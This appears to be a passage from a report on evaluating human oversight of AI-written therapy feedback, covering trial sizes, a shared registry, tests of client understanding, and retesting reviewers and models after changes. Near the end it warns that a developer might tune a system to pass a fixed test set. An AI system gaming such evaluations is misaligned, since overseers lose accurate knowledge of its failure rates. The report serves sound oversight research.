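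Even this trial would be too small to show which arrangement lets fewer real errors through. In the example service, serious errors would get past full review in 0.15% of all messages and past the alert in 0.22%. Detecting that difference would take about 59,000 messages per group, or about 6,600 clients receiving nine messages each. The trial can show whether clients get better and whether the error rates are roughly what the service expected. Until many services pool their results, planted errors are the only practical way to compare how many errors each arrangement misses.

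A registry would pool the data by collecting a standard record from every participating service. The record should include the oversight arrangement, the model version, the number of clients who started, and every serious harm or near miss, whether or not anyone blames the AI. Ten services with 5,000 clients each per year would together pass 47,000 clients in the first year.

Registry data could make close review look dangerous, because services will probably review their most unwell clients most closely, and those clients will have more crises. A larger registry wouldn't fix this bias, but services could reduce it by introducing changes in a random order. If 20 clinics plan to move from full review to alerts, for example, two randomly chosen clinics could switch each month, and researchers could compare them with the clinics that were still waiting.

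### Testing whether clients understood

A disclosure also needs testing, because a service may send an accurate notice that few people take in. The Stockholm researchers asked clients to guess who had written their feedback, which suited a trial with false labels. A service that tells the truth can ask questions with right answers, perhaps in the third week:

- Who writes the first draft of your feedback?
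- Does a person read it before you do?
- If you wrote on a Saturday night that you were thinking of suicide, when would somebody first see it?

The Saturday question matters most because a client who wrongly thinks that a therapist is watching may wait for a reply instead of phoning for help, while one who wrongly thinks that nobody reads her messages may miss some reassurance. The service should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately, correct them at once, and offer "I don't know" as an answer so that clients don't have to guess.

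It can also compare wordings without deceiving anyone, by randomly assigning clients to different truthful notices. If 60% answer correctly after one notice and 75% after another, about 150 clients per notice would be enough to detect the difference. This would cost far less than a treatment trial.

### Repeating the tests after a change

Results for one model may not hold for the next. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that ChatGPT's advice on one patient case stayed much the same in repeated tests until August 2023. That advice was to send the patient to the emergency department. With the versions available in May 2024, the same prompts sometimes produced a recommendation for a stress test within two or three days instead.

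The Stockholm trial switched models after the first weeks, and Tessa's upgrade completely changed how it produced answers. Torous adds that the instructions given to a model, its safety filters and the interface around it can all affect what users receive. A service should test again after a change to any of these, even if the model's name stays the same.

A fixed set of difficult client exercises tests the AI itself more efficiently than a random sample of ordinary ones. If the old version fails on 5% of the difficult exercises and the new one on 15%, about 140 exercises would usually be enough to detect the increase. Clinicians could read both sets of replies in 14 hours. Some of the exercises should be new each time, and the service should keep them private, in case a developer tunes the system to pass the test.

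The reviewers need retesting too. A newer model may make more plausible mistakes than the clumsy ones reviewers have learned to look for, so a planted error from last year's model could be too easy to catch. Reviewers can also change while the model stays the same. Lamm and colleagues warn that therapists who rely on AI drafts for a long time may become worse at writing replies themselves, and their sense of a good reply may shift towards what the AI writes. A service could guard against this by having each therapist write a few replies a month without a draft, and by asking clinicians who don't use the AI to help write the answer key.
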